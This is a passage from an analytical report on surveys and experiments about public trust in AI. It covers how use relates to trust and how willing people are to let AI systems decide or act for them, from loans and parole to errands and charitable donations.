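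Pollsters could not settle the matter by publishing separate trust figures for users and non-users in each poll. Trust would fall in both groups if less trusting people were becoming users, as in this example, but also if people in general were losing trust while using AI was increasing it. To tell these explanations apart, pollsters would have to follow the same individuals over time.

### Surveys that follow the same people

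In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and 1,488 in the summer of 2023. They recruited each sample separately, collected the answers anonymously and compared the waves with tests for two independent samples. Because they did not track the same people over time, their results show how Swiss opinion changed overall but not which individuals changed their minds.

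Respondents in two survey waves rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make seven kinds of decision, including medical diagnoses, loan decisions and the release of prisoners. Averaged across these decisions, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share answering "definitely acceptable" fell from 13% to 10%. By the second wave, about 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT, which did not exist at the time of the first. Acceptance therefore fell over a period in which experience with AI increased greatly.

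This is still weak evidence about how use affects trust. Swiss news coverage of AI tripled over the period, and Baumann and colleagues suggest that stories about invented facts and bias increased scepticism. People with university degrees kept roughly the same views, while less educated people became more critical. The survey also measured acceptance rather than trust, and Baumann and colleagues say their study does not clarify the causes.

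In *From "usefulness" to "dependence"*, Zhang (2026) surveyed the same 524 students at three Chinese universities four times between June 2024 and December 2025. Their average trust in generative AI fell at first, levelled off, and then rose above its starting point. If use built trust steadily, trust should have risen from the start. Growing worry about the technology is unlikely to explain the initial fall, because the students' concerns about its performance and data handling declined from each survey to the next.

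The later rise might reflect experience or better products, since language models improved greatly over those 18 months. Separating the two would require a comparison group of students who did not use AI, but Zhang recruited only people who had already used it. Almost all of them were women studying the humanities or social sciences.

The panel offers some support for the view that trust leads to use. Students who trusted AI more in the first survey reported, 18 months later, a stronger intention to continue using it (standardised coefficient 0.40). But they may have had a stronger intention from the start. Zhang measured initial intention but left it out of the model, so the coefficient does not show that trust changed their intentions.

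Other repeated surveys suggest that trust changes early and then settles. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave study of how people solve problems with AI, the average rating of AI's reliability on an eight-point scale rose from 4.1 to 5.0, then slipped to 4.9. The standard deviation fell from 1.5 to 1.0, which could mean that experience brought people's estimates closer together or that participants with extreme views dropped out. But ratings of how safely AI systems handle data declined.

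*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found that students' first impressions of GitHub Copilot, an AI system that writes code, sometimes changed with longer use. The students used Copilot briefly and then for a longer project. They reported rising trust more often after the first use than after the project, and falling trust less often. Among students whose trust had risen at first, 48.6% said that it rose again and 40% said that it fell, though those percentages suggest a group of only about 35 students. Still, a survey taken after the first session would have given much clearer support for the claim that use builds trust than one taken a few weeks later.

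### Trials that assign people to use a chatbot

In a trial, researchers decide who uses AI, so people's existing trust can't determine which group they are in. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, came closest to running the trial needed to answer this question. They assigned 89 people to use ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, and asked 60 others to use AI and the internet as usual. The assigned conversations were about personal subjects such as relationships, stress at work or health. The two groups were similar in gender, mental health and previous AI use.

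Chandra and colleagues estimated the effect by subtracting the comparison group's change from the assigned group's change, a method called difference-in-differences. Feelings of attachment to AI, for example, rose by 60.8% in the assigned group and 27.8% in the comparison group, so the estimated effect was 33 percentage points.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of assigned use (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
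|---|---|---|
| Attachment to AI | 33.0 | 2.3 to 63.7 |
| Perceived empathy of AI | 25.8 | 10.8 to 40.8 |
| Satisfaction with AI | 11.3 | 0.2 to 22.3 |
| Perceived helpfulness of AI | 7.7 | −2.7 to 18.2 |
| General attitude towards AI | 1.8 | −1.9 to 5.6 |

Five weeks of daily conversation made people feel closer to a chatbot but did not clearly change their attitude toward AI in general. A large effect on general attitude is unlikely, because the interval for that estimate is narrow. The result for satisfaction is less certain than it looks, because the assigned group started out less satisfied than the comparison group (3.41 versus 3.73 on a five-point scale) and so had more room to improve.

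None of these outcomes measures trust on its own. The perceived empathy scale included questions on understanding and trust, but the main result combines them with questions on emotional responsiveness. At the end of the trial, people in the assigned group said they had become more comfortable discussing their health and seeking personal help from AI. This is closer to trust in the sense of a willingness to be vulnerable, but Chandra and colleagues did not measure comfort at the start and relied on participants to recall the change. Many people in both groups also already used AI, so the trial compared more use with less.

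A larger trial cannot show whether using a chatbot builds trust either. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different ways of using a chatbot, but everyone used one, and the researchers measured trust only at the end. The trial can show only whether one way of using a chatbot leads to more trust than another.

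No study described here isolates the effect of use on trust. A trial could do this by recruiting people who have never used a chatbot, randomly assigning half of them to start using one, and asking everyone the same trust question before and after. It would also need to keep surveying people who stopped using the chatbot, since leaving them out would overstate the effect. If 20% of non-users trusted AI at the start, as in NORC's poll, researchers would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%.

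### What people learn from AI's mistakes

Older research gives a reason to expect use to reduce trust. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed some participants a statistical model's forecasts and how accurate those forecasts were. Participants then chose whether to bet on the model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

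One reason frequent users trust language models more, despite having had the most chances to see them fail, may be that they often miss the failures. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each forecast, but someone who asks a chatbot about tenancy law may never learn whether the answer was right. Zhang cites a controlled experiment in which students had trouble spotting errors that AI stated confidently, and reported more trust and satisfaction as a result. In Li and Aral's search experiment, invented references raised trust as much as real ones, which also suggests that people often miss errors.

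When users do notice errors, they may stop trusting AI for one task but still trust it for others. Bouyzourn and Birch interviewed four of the Edinburgh students in their survey. One, a postgraduate in biomedical AI, had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, then looked up its references and found that some did not exist. He stopped trusting it for complex work but kept using it for grammar. A computer science undergraduate had checked its answers, found them "accurate or close enough", and trusted it more than at the start, though not for important tasks. A languages student lost confidence after noticing that ChatGPT repeated the same sentence structures and said little.

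The Edinburgh survey shows a similar division by task. Students trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising, where they can run the program or compare the summary with the original. They gave some of their lowest ratings to its citations. Yet students who trusted its citations had the highest overall trust. Bouyzourn and Birch interpret this as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It could also mean that generally trusting students gave high ratings to everything.

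Learning which tasks AI does well could make frequent users more trusting without making them gullible. Someone who has found that a chatbot is good at spreadsheet formulas and bad at citations will ask it for more formulas and fewer citations. Most of the answers they get will then be good, and they may have those answers in mind when a pollster asks about AI "in general". An occasional user who has not learned this gets a larger share of bad answers.

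### Knowing more about AI

Frequent users might trust AI more because they understand it better and so see its value. The evidence on knowledge and trust is mixed, largely because researchers measure knowledge in different ways. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who knew less about AI were more open to using it. The paper attributes this to their stronger sense that AI is magical.

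The Edinburgh survey fits that finding. Among students with the same frequency of use, those who said they understood how language models work had about 0.4 times the odds of giving ChatGPT a higher trust rating. Trust was therefore higher with more frequent use but lower with reported understanding, although the result for understanding only just reached statistical significance.

*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* found that trust was more closely related to how people rated their own AI literacy than to how often they used AI. The standardised coefficient between trust and self-rated literacy was 0.69. After adjustment for characteristics such as age, education and years of internet use, trust accounted for a further 45% of the variation in self-rated literacy, but only 9% of the variation in how often people used AI.

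A link that strong suggests that the two scales partly measure the same thing. People who enjoy using AI may rate both their own skill and the system's answers highly. Feeling able to use a model well is also different from understanding how it produces text. People who feel skilled at writing prompts have a reason to expect good results, but knowing that a language model predicts likely words gives a student a specific reason to doubt its references.

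In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, Americans who said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI were about twice as likely to trust its information at least most of the time as those who said they knew hardly anything (about 25% against 12%). But half of those who said they knew a great deal were very concerned about AI, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

The Rutgers quiz suggests that knowledge cannot explain why frequent users trust AI more. Daily users scored only one point higher than the average adult, and such a small difference in knowledge could hardly produce a large difference in trust. But many more daily users think they understand AI.

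Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers report, said that AI use "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge", meaning people's confidence in their own understanding. Like NORC in its remark about familiarity, she infers an effect by comparing users with everyone else, and people who are comfortable with technology may simply use AI more. Her claim is at least consistent with the trend. As use spread between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Americans who said they understood the basics of how AI works rose from 50% to 59%.

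## Willingness to let AI decide

A person who trusts a chatbot's answers may still refuse to let it act on them. Stated willingness to delegate is what people say they would let a system decide, usually when asked about a situation they have never faced. It depends on how much the system would do before a human steps in. The arrangements that surveys describe fall into roughly five levels, shown here using a train journey as an example.

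| Degree | What the AI system does | What the traveller still does |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Lists trains and fares | Chooses and books |
| Recommends | Suggests the 9:40 | Accepts or rejects the suggestion, and books |
| Prepares an action for approval | Fills in the booking and waits | Confirms or cancels it |
| Acts within limits | Books any ticket under £50 without asking | Sets the limit beforehand |
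| Decides with no human review | Books whichever ticket it judges best, at any price | Nothing |

Many survey questions about AI agents are about whether people see a decision before or after the agent acts on it. If a system only prepares bookings, the traveller sees each one before any money is spent, but if it can make bookings itself within set limits, the traveller finds out afterwards.

Few surveys offer all five degrees as answers. The Rutgers survey asked whether AI should make the final decision, only assist, or play no part. Two people who chose "assist" might want very different things, because it could mean summarising a job application or drafting a rejection that needs only a manager's signature.

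Even without a particular task in mind, people trust AI less to act than to inform. In December 2025, YouGov found that 31% of Americans trusted AI at least somewhat to provide information or recommendations, while 18% trusted it to make decisions or take actions. Distrust rose from 41% to 53%. YouGov put the two questions to separate samples of about 1,200 people, four days apart, and the gap is far larger than chance would produce. In Britain, YouGov found a similar drop, from 28% to 14%. (Its British summary gives the second figure as 18%, the same as the American one, but the detailed answers add up to 14%.)

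### Loans, jobs and parole

Support for AI is lowest when an institution would use it to make a decision about someone. Fewer than one in ten Americans in the Rutgers survey would give AI the final say in college admissions, priority for medical procedures, loans, hiring or parole. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% said AI should play no part. Another 34% would let it assist with hiring, and 26% with parole.

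Only a minority of respondents would accept AI as either an assistant or the final decision-maker, less than 44% for hiring and less than 36% for parole. Katherine Ognyanova of Rutgers nevertheless summarised the results by saying that people are "somewhat comfortable with a role for AI". More people reject any involvement of AI than would accept it as an assistant. The parole figures leave out more than a tenth of respondents, who were probably unsure.

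Americans were more open to AI when Quinnipiac University (2026) asked about medical scans. Most wanted an AI tool and a human to read the scans together. But unlike the Rutgers question, Quinnipiac's assumed that the tool was more accurate. A scan also has a correct reading, whereas giving one patient priority for a procedure makes another wait.

The Rutgers respondents were volunteers, but a survey using a probability sample found similar results. For Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), NORC questioned 4,073 US adults from its randomly selected panel. 20% were at least somewhat comfortable with AI that approves or denies mortgage applications, and 46% were very uncomfortable. The 20% is higher than the Rutgers result for loans, perhaps because the question did not rule out a human supervisor and because feeling somewhat comfortable with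 a practice is a weaker endorsement than saying it should be allowed.

People accept some decisions that AI makes without asking them. In the same survey, 62% were comfortable with AI that flags possible fraud and freezes accounts if needed. A mistaken freeze could leave someone unable to pay for groceries, but freezing an account protects the customer's money and the bank can reverse it, whereas someone whose mortgage application is rejected may lose the house they hoped to buy.

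People who knew that AI had decided on their own credit were also less hostile than one might expect from the 20%, with 37% feeling positive about the experience and 34% negative. Many had presumably received the credit they wanted, while people who only imagine AI judging a mortgage application may be more likely to imagine a refusal.

Consumer Reports also asked how much people trusted financial companies to use AI responsibly. It found that 39% had at least some trust in them to use it for evaluating applications "to help decide" whether to approve them, and 35% had at least some trust in them to use it for making the decisions. This gap was only four points, compared with more than 24 points for hiring in the Rutgers survey. The most likely reason is that the Consumer Reports question was about the companies' conduct and did not say that there would be no human review. A respondent could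 read "making decisions about loan or credit approvals" and imagine a loan officer checking the result. The Rutgers question ruled out human review, so its low figure measures opposition to unsupervised decisions more directly.

An applicant cannot approve each step of a bank's decision as a customer can approve a purchase, so people want other forms of control. In the Consumer Reports survey, 77% thought consumers should have the right to opt out of AI decisions on major financial matters, and half said a simple way to dispute or appeal such decisions would increase their trust. Rutgers found that 76% wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants. These demands apply even where AI only assists, because a rejected applicant may want to know that a program ranked the applications before a manager read them.

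### Rules and community decisions

The Collective Intelligence Project asked about community decisions in the ninth round of Global Dialogues. About half of participants preferred an AI that only explains the issues. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them and only 8.4% wanted a human to, so most of the resistance was to giving up the decision at all, rather than to giving it to an AI.

This is compatible with the 37% who agree that AI could make better decisions than their representatives. A woman might most like her neighbours to decide with AI's help, accept a decision by AI as her second choice, and trust politicians least. She can truthfully agree that AI would decide better than her representatives and still choose the AI that only explains, because the agreement question compares AI with politicians and doesn't include the option she prefers.

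A person might also think that AI would decide well but has no right to decide. Even on the assumption that AI is more accurate than humans, 65.8% of participants rejected it as a lawmaker and 70.6% as a sentencing judge. When YouGov asked about political decisions without mentioning accuracy, a similar share of Americans (63%) said they would never trust AI to make them.

Global Dialogues participants also rated possible reasons. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed that humans should decide because they are the ones affected, while AI "is not affected at all". Making AI more accurate would not answer this objection. Taken literally, the objection would also exclude human judges, because courts remove judges from cases whose outcomes affect them. Participants may have meant that a decision-maker should understand what a punishment or rule is like for the people who live under it,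 or should be accountable to them. Those are reasons to prefer a human judge to an AI system even when the outcome affects neither.

Support was lower for AI speaking for participants than for AI helping them. About 31% were comfortable with AI generating their arguments and 27% with AI representing those arguments, but fewer than 10% were comfortable with AI attending a meeting in their place. Similarly, 38% said AI should find common ground between people whenever that might be useful, while 13.5% would base new policy or rules on the common ground it found.

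However, a third of participants would prefer a quick answer from an AI that applies existing rules over a longer in-person meeting, about nine times the share who wanted AI to decide community matters for them. This may be partly because the AI only applies rules that people have already made, the role in which Nyilasy and colleagues also found AI more acceptable. Some participants may also have chosen the AI to avoid a long meeting.

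More participants wanted assistance from AI than from a human. For decisions about spending local taxes, 47.8% wanted AI assistance and 28.0% wanted human assistance. AI's lead was smaller for local services (46.7% against 35.8%). The participants were mostly young and digitally engaged, so this lead might shrink or disappear among older people who rarely go online. The participants' refusal to let AI make the rules probably depends less on the sample, because YouGov's result for American adults is close to theirs.

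### Errands and money

Large majorities want to approve what an AI system does even when it handles their own decisions, which should be easier to delegate because they can set a limit or take the task back. In the US, 68% told YouGov that they would never trust AI to act on their behalf without reviewing each action. Around eight in ten Global Dialogues participants preferred agents that ask first, even for ordinary matters such as organising family logistics, as well as for money and medical actions.

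In YouGov's British survey, 72% would not trust AI to act without prior approval, but only 42% ruled out letting it make travel decisions. At least 30% therefore rejected unapproved action in general but not AI travel decisions. The general question did not say what the AI would be doing, which probably raised the number who refused. Some respondents may have been thinking of their bank account when they answered it. Others may have assumed, when asked about travel, that they would confirm the trip before paying for it.

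A survey that named specific tasks found somewhat less refusal, but still a lot. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that half of 1,442 Australian adults would not let an agent do any of ten common tasks without checking first. The most accepted task was adding items to a shopping list, which 25% would allow, or about half of those who did not reject all ten.

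Three-quarters of respondents did not allow an AI agent to add milk to a list. Fear of the consequences can hardly explain this, because adding milk to a list involves no spending and takes a second to undo. Lack of interest may explain more, since 51% in the same survey said they would not consider using a personal agent at all. People who see no use for an agent have little reason to give it permission, whether or not they trust it.

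The Consumer Reports survey asked about financial tasks that an agent would do "without needing your approval each time".

| Action by an AI agent | At least somewhat comfortable | Very uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Move money between the customer's accounts to avoid fees | 32% | 34% |
| Switch to cheaper insurance or credit | 31% | 32% |
| Buy routine products that are running low | About 24% | 39% |
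| Buy and sell investments that match the customer's goals | About 24% | 37% |
| Apply for a loan or credit card | About 15% | 54% |

The size of a possible mistake does not fully explain this order. More people were comfortable with an agent switching their insurance than buying products such as shampoo, even though the wrong insurance could cost thousands of dollars and an unwanted bottle of shampoo costs only a few. The two most acceptable actions both save money, while buying products spends it and a new loan creates a debt, so people may be judging an agent's purpose as well as its risks.

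When asked what would make them more comfortable with such agents, 47% of respondents chose being able to speak with a human who could override or stop the agent, 45% being able to approve each action, 44% full reimbursement for mistakes, and 43% an easy way to undo an action. In the sixth round of Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project also found that three-quarters of daily work users considered automatic refunds for AI's financial mistakes very important, and 94% wanted a person to step in when AI makes an error. Approving actions in advance is therefore only one way to make delegation acceptable. But these safeguards may not make people comfortable enough to use an agent, and a quarter of Americans said nothing would make them comfortable with one.

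Almost all these answers come from people who have not used this kind of AI. Only 1% of the Consumer Reports sample said they had used a financial service in which AI acted for them without following fixed rules. Most of those who described the service meant ordinary automation, such as overdraft protection.

People still seem to want to approve AI agents' actions after they have had time to discuss the subject. In November 2025, 503 people in the US and India took part in a deliberative poll, in which participants read balanced briefing materials, question experts and discuss the issues in small groups. According to *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to these riskier uses if the agent had safeguards, such as having to get approval before finalising an action.

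Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes the same result as greater openness to "agent autonomy". This is a generous reading, because an agent that needs final approval may work alone for hours, but the user still decides whether to take the action it prepared. Meta was one of six companies that collaborated on the forum and has an interest in whether people accept agents.

Some people would let AI act within limits. In *The Delegation Contract*, a survey of 1,050 people by the market research firm Blackbox and the identity verification company Sumsub, 44% would let agents take only limited actions in apps the respondents choose. In a survey by the consultancy EY (2026), 36% of respondents would prefer AI to apply discounts at checkout automatically rather than assist them or make recommendations. Both figures are higher than most results for letting AI act without review.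 Even so, nearly two-thirds of EY's respondents did not choose automatic action, although the worst likely outcome was a missed discount.

### Forty-five everyday tasks

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of which tasks people would delegate to AI. It surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before, recruited between April and July 2026, first through the researchers' own networks and then through Prolific. The survey covered 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life. Each participant judged one randomly chosen task per area, for a total of 2,601 evaluations.

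For each task, participants imagined that an AI system could do all of it and rated how much they would want the system to do, from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4).

| Area | Examples of tasks | Average answer (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels, tracking lost baggage | 2.40 |
| Communication | Translating, scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning | Practising a language, writing code | 2.26 |
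| Household | Finding recipes, checking for gas leaks | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Managing subscriptions, budgeting | 2.07 |
| Workplace | Reviewing job applicants, claiming expenses | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Interpreting symptoms, planning workouts | 1.95 |
| Creative work | Writing stories, designing games | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Keeping a journal, finding ways to cope with stress | 1.51 |

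Small differences in this list could be due to chance, but the drop for mental health is clear. There, 31.8% of answers were "none", compared with 10.4% for travel. Personal finance divided people more than its average suggests: 18.7% of answers were "none" and 17.0% were "the entire amount".

Across all tasks, 15.0% of answers were for full automation and 16.0% were for none. Most people wanted AI to do part of the work. The 15% is higher than the Rutgers result for final decisions, but the two are not comparable because "the entire amount" describes how much of the work AI does. Someone could want AI to do all the work of booking a trip and still expect to approve the itinerary. Wheeler and colleagues separate execution, meaning how much of the task AI performs, from authority over consequential actions. The five degrees of delegation combine the two, which makes poll questions easier to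 classify but hides this difference.

Participants also rated how much they trusted different parties to complete each task, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.02 for an AI agent, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a team of both, so participants trusted the team about as much as the human alone. However, people usually do most of these tasks, such as finding recipes and packing suitcases, themselves rather than hire someone. The study did not ask how much participants trusted themselves, so it cannot show whether they would delegate because they expected AI to do better or because they would rather not do the task.

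Participants who worried more that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted to hand over less of the task, even after Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for trust. Concern about privacy varied widely between areas, but after the same adjustment it made no difference to how much participants wanted to hand over. Learning had the highest average trust in AI (3.33) but ranked behind travel and communication for automation, possibly because students who trust an AI tutor still have to learn the material themselves.

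Participants who wanted AI to do at least some of a task described how it should do so. In 48.0% of usable answers, they wanted AI to carry out the task or take an action, and in 66.2% they wanted help, suggestions or collaboration. About a quarter of answers included both. For scheduling appointments, 76.8% wanted AI to do the task itself. Wheeler and colleagues call the typical preference "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work while humans keep authority over important steps. For example, one participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

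The counts give this interpretation limited support. Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept review, approval or final say for the human, far below the 68% of Americans who told YouGov they would want to review each action. The gap may arise because Wheeler and colleagues did not ask about approval, and many people who would want it did not think to mention it. Or pollsters may exaggerate how much approval matters to people by raising the subject. A study that showed participants a finished booking, with the option of confirming it or letting it proceed, would be more informative than either kind of question.

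Participants also said how much they would pay, with a median of $10 for a one-time service and $5 a month for a subscription. One participant answered $200,000. Those who wanted more automation were more likely to offer something, but among participants willing to pay, they did not offer significantly more. This suggests that the stated preferences are somewhat meaningful, though the payments were hypothetical.

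### Does using AI make people more willing to delegate?

In the main analysis of Wheeler and colleagues' study, a linear regression that accounted for each person having given nine answers, participants who had already used AI for a task wanted 0.164 points more automation of it than others did, on a scale from 0 to 4 (95% confidence interval 0.075 to 0.253). How often they used language models in general had no statistically significant effect, so someone who writes code with AI every day may be no more willing than others to let it plan a holiday.

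In a second analysis, which treated the five answers as ordered categories, people who had used AI for the same task had higher odds of wanting more automation (odds ratio 1.42, 1.17 to 1.71). If 15% of people without such experience wanted full automation, about 20% of similar people with it would. This analysis left out general frequency of use, so the contrast between the two kinds of experience comes only from the linear regression.

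Trust was a much stronger predictor. Each additional point of trust in the AI agent was associated with 0.473 points more automation, or an odds ratio of 3.03. Part of this association may come from how the questions were asked. Asking how much people trust an agent "to complete this task for you" is close to asking how much of the task they want it to do, and participants answered both questions within minutes of each other.

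Because the regression holds trust constant, it may understate the effect of use. If using AI for a task raised trust in it by half a point, the wish for automation would rise by about 0.24 points, at 0.473 points per point of trust. That is more than the 0.164-point estimated effect of use, but the regression would count it as an effect of trust, even though use caused it. The regression also holds constant people's expected savings and how much they want AI to take the lead, both of which could change with experience.

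The error could also run the other way, because people who like handing over tasks may have tried AI for them first. The 0.164 would then partly reflect an existing preference. Wheeler and colleagues also grouped participants who had never done a task with those who had done it without AI, so some of the difference could come from familiarity with the task. For example, someone who has spent an evening chasing lost luggage has a reason to want help with it, whether or not they used AI.

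The regression found no effect for general frequency of AI use, but it may have missed one because the participants were so alike. All had used AI, 54% used language models daily or more often, and about 62% had a positive attitude to AI. A survey that included people who never use AI would have a better chance of detecting an effect. The regression also adjusts for general attitude, self-rated knowledge and familiarity with language models, which overlap with frequency and leave less variation for frequency to explain. The averages for individual tasks are also probably higher than they would be among the general public.

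Consumer Reports compared people who had used an AI tool in the previous three months with everyone else, and its results suggest that the effect of use depends on the kind of decision. Among users, 47% were very comfortable with AI that finds the fastest way home through traffic, compared with 25% of the others. For an algorithm that uses data from people's cars to set their insurance premiums, the figures were 6% and 4%. One difference between the two is that drivers can ignore a suggested route but not a premium set by their insurer.

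## Whether stated trust predicts handing over a decision

One might expect people who say they trust AI to let it decide things for them. But that conclusion depends on more than their answer to a pollster. Written out step by step, the argument is:

1. People say they trust AI.
2. They trust it in the respect the decision requires, such as its knowledge of tax law or its loyalty to them.
3. They would do in a real decision what they say they would do in an imagined one.
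4. Only a lack of trust stops people from delegating.
5. Therefore, people who say they trust AI would hand the decision over.

Polls mostly provide evidence about the first step. To test the others, researchers can run what economists call an incentivised experiment. They give people a real decision, make their payment depend on the outcome and record whether they hand the decision to an AI system.

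### Belief in the AI's accuracy

In a survey by Wheeler and colleagues, participants who trusted AI more were also more likely to want to delegate tasks to it, but they only imagined handing the tasks over.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) recorded whether people actually handed decisions to an AI. In the study, 240 US adults did ten rounds of each of three tasks with a simulated AI assistant: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. In every round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer for them, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants received £2.25 plus a performance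 bonus of up to £3, which is at most 10p for each of the 30 decisions.

Participants who expected the AI to be right were more likely to let it answer. In the logistic regressions, the coefficient for belief was between 1.6 and 1.8, with belief measured from 0 to 1. At the middle value of 1.7, a belief 10 percentage points higher multiplies the odds of delegating by about 1.19, so someone who delegated half the time would do so about 54% of the time. Going from certainty that the AI is wrong to certainty that it is right would multiply the odds by about 5.5, enough to raise the chance of delegating from 30% to 70%. In that example, even people who were certain would act against their belief 30% of the time.

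One reason is that people also consider how well they would do themselves. When Biswas and colleagues put people's confidence in the AI and in their own ability in the same model, 10 points more confidence in their own ability lowered the odds of delegating by about 14%. Someone who wanted only the highest bonus would delegate whenever they thought the AI was more likely to be right than they were, but a question about trust in AI doesn't measure how likely they think they are to be right.

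Belief made less difference for questions about pictures. Participants already delegated often on that task, so a stronger belief had less room to increase delegation.

A belief about whether the AI will get the next answer right is much more specific than the trust that polls measure. Before the tasks began, Biswas and colleagues measured how ready participants were to trust automation in general, which is closer to what polls measure. Each additional point on the five-point scale was associated with an 8.4-percentage-point higher initial belief in the AI's accuracy. That difference in belief alone would raise the share of decisions a person delegates from 50% to about 54%. General trust also predicted delegation separately from belief, so its full effect is probably larger.

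Other researchers have found no such link. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which people's propensity to trust did not predict how much they relied on AI. It focuses instead on the trust a user reported at the end of the previous problem, and says that users with low trust are more likely to disregard correct recommendations and users with high trust are more likely to accept incorrect ones. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) also cites research on both sides, including a study that identified subjective trust as a primary driver of delegation and another in which reported trust did not match actual reliance. Differences in when trust was measured, and in what people were asked about, could explain some of the disagreement. A user's opinion of a system just after working with it should predict the next decision better than a general attitude does, and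 most polls measure the general attitude.

### Trusting AI for one thing and not another

A person who trusts AI with grammar may not trust it with travel plans. Biswas and colleagues measured how far trust carries over from one task to another by having participants use the same assistant for different tasks. Participants whose belief in the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with a belief about 3 points higher. The figure was about 4 points under a second estimation method.

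The tasks had little in common, and the assistant's accuracy on one did not predict its accuracy on another, so a fully rational participant would not have carried beliefs about the assistant from one task to the next. Participants did carry some over. Because part of what people think about AI in a new task is a general impression, general questions about trust have some predictive value. But most of the difference between two people's beliefs disappeared when the task changed.

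Participants also changed this impression by only about half as much as new evidence warranted under Bayes' rule. Someone who moves from a task that AI does well to one it does badly may therefore delegate too much for a while. A poll would record this person's trust correctly, but that trust would be based partly on AI's performance on the previous task.

Trust in accuracy also differs from trust in motives. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) measured stated trust and behaviour in the same people. Participants reported whether they trusted the AI system and the information it provided. They then played a game in which they received 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number to the AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to return. A participant who sent all 100 would finish with 150 if the AI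 returned half of the resulting 300, and with nothing if it kept them all.

The researchers told participants that the AI wanted to maximise its own points, so someone could be certain that its facts were correct and still have good reason to send it nothing. A weak correlation between stated trust and points sent in such a study would not show that people misreport their trust, because the questions were mostly about competence and the game was about generosity.

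### Imagined and real decisions

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, tested directly whether people delegate as readily in a real decision as in an imagined one. Participants chose whether the researchers would donate, in their name, $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The net was the default. Before choosing, some participants could hand the decision to an AI system, and others could hand it to another participant. Nobody who delegated would learn what the delegate chose.

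In the first experiment, with 800 participants who were mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the other person. The second experiment involved more than 4,800 people in Germany and the United States. Half of them made a real decision, with one in ten donations paid out, while the rest knew that no donation would follow.

| Delegate on offer | Share who delegated an imagined decision | Share who delegated a real decision |
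|---|---|---|
| AI system | 25.9% | 29.7% |
| Another participant | 20.7% | 15.9% |

People delegated to AI slightly more often when the decision was real than when it was imagined, and to a person less often. Asking only about the imagined decision would have given about the right share of people delegating to AI, but would have put AI's lead over a human at 5 percentage points instead of 14. Hypothetical questions can evidently understate willingness to delegate as well as overstate it.

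The two situations differed in effort as well as consequences. Participants who declined to delegate had to choose between the charities only when the decision was real, so delegating saved them some effort in that case. This could explain why more people delegated to AI when the decision was real, but not why fewer delegated to a person.

The results also seem to contradict the studies in which people objected to machines making moral decisions. The participants' role may explain the difference. Bigman and Gray asked people to judge machines that made decisions about other people, whereas Hüholt and Szech gave people a hard choice and a way to avoid it. Participants who found the decision very difficult were far more likely to delegate it than those who found it very easy (41.0% against 16.8% in the second experiment). The human delegate was also just another participant, and a doctor or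 a charity expert might have attracted more people than the AI did.

About 70% of the people who could delegate a real decision to AI made it themselves, even though delegating was easy. The experiment is a poor guide to how people would make decisions about their own affairs, because the donation did not affect their pay.

### When the wish to delegate comes first

Participants in the first experiment explained their choices in their own words. Of those who delegated to AI, 44% expected it to make a better decision and 19% wanted to hand over responsibility. Of those who delegated to a person, only 4% expected a better decision, while 44% wanted to hand over responsibility.

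These percentages come from groups of very different sizes, about 68 people who delegated to AI and 27 who delegated to a human. Although they suggest that people use humans to escape responsibility and AI to get better decisions, about as many people gave responsibility as their reason for delegating to AI (13) as for delegating to a human (12). About 30 people delegated to AI because they thought it would decide better, compared with about one who delegated to a human for that reason, and this accounts for most of the difference in group size.

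They had little basis for thinking so, because Hüholt and Szech told participants nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was. The AI was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it imitated the kind of judgement the human delegate could have provided.

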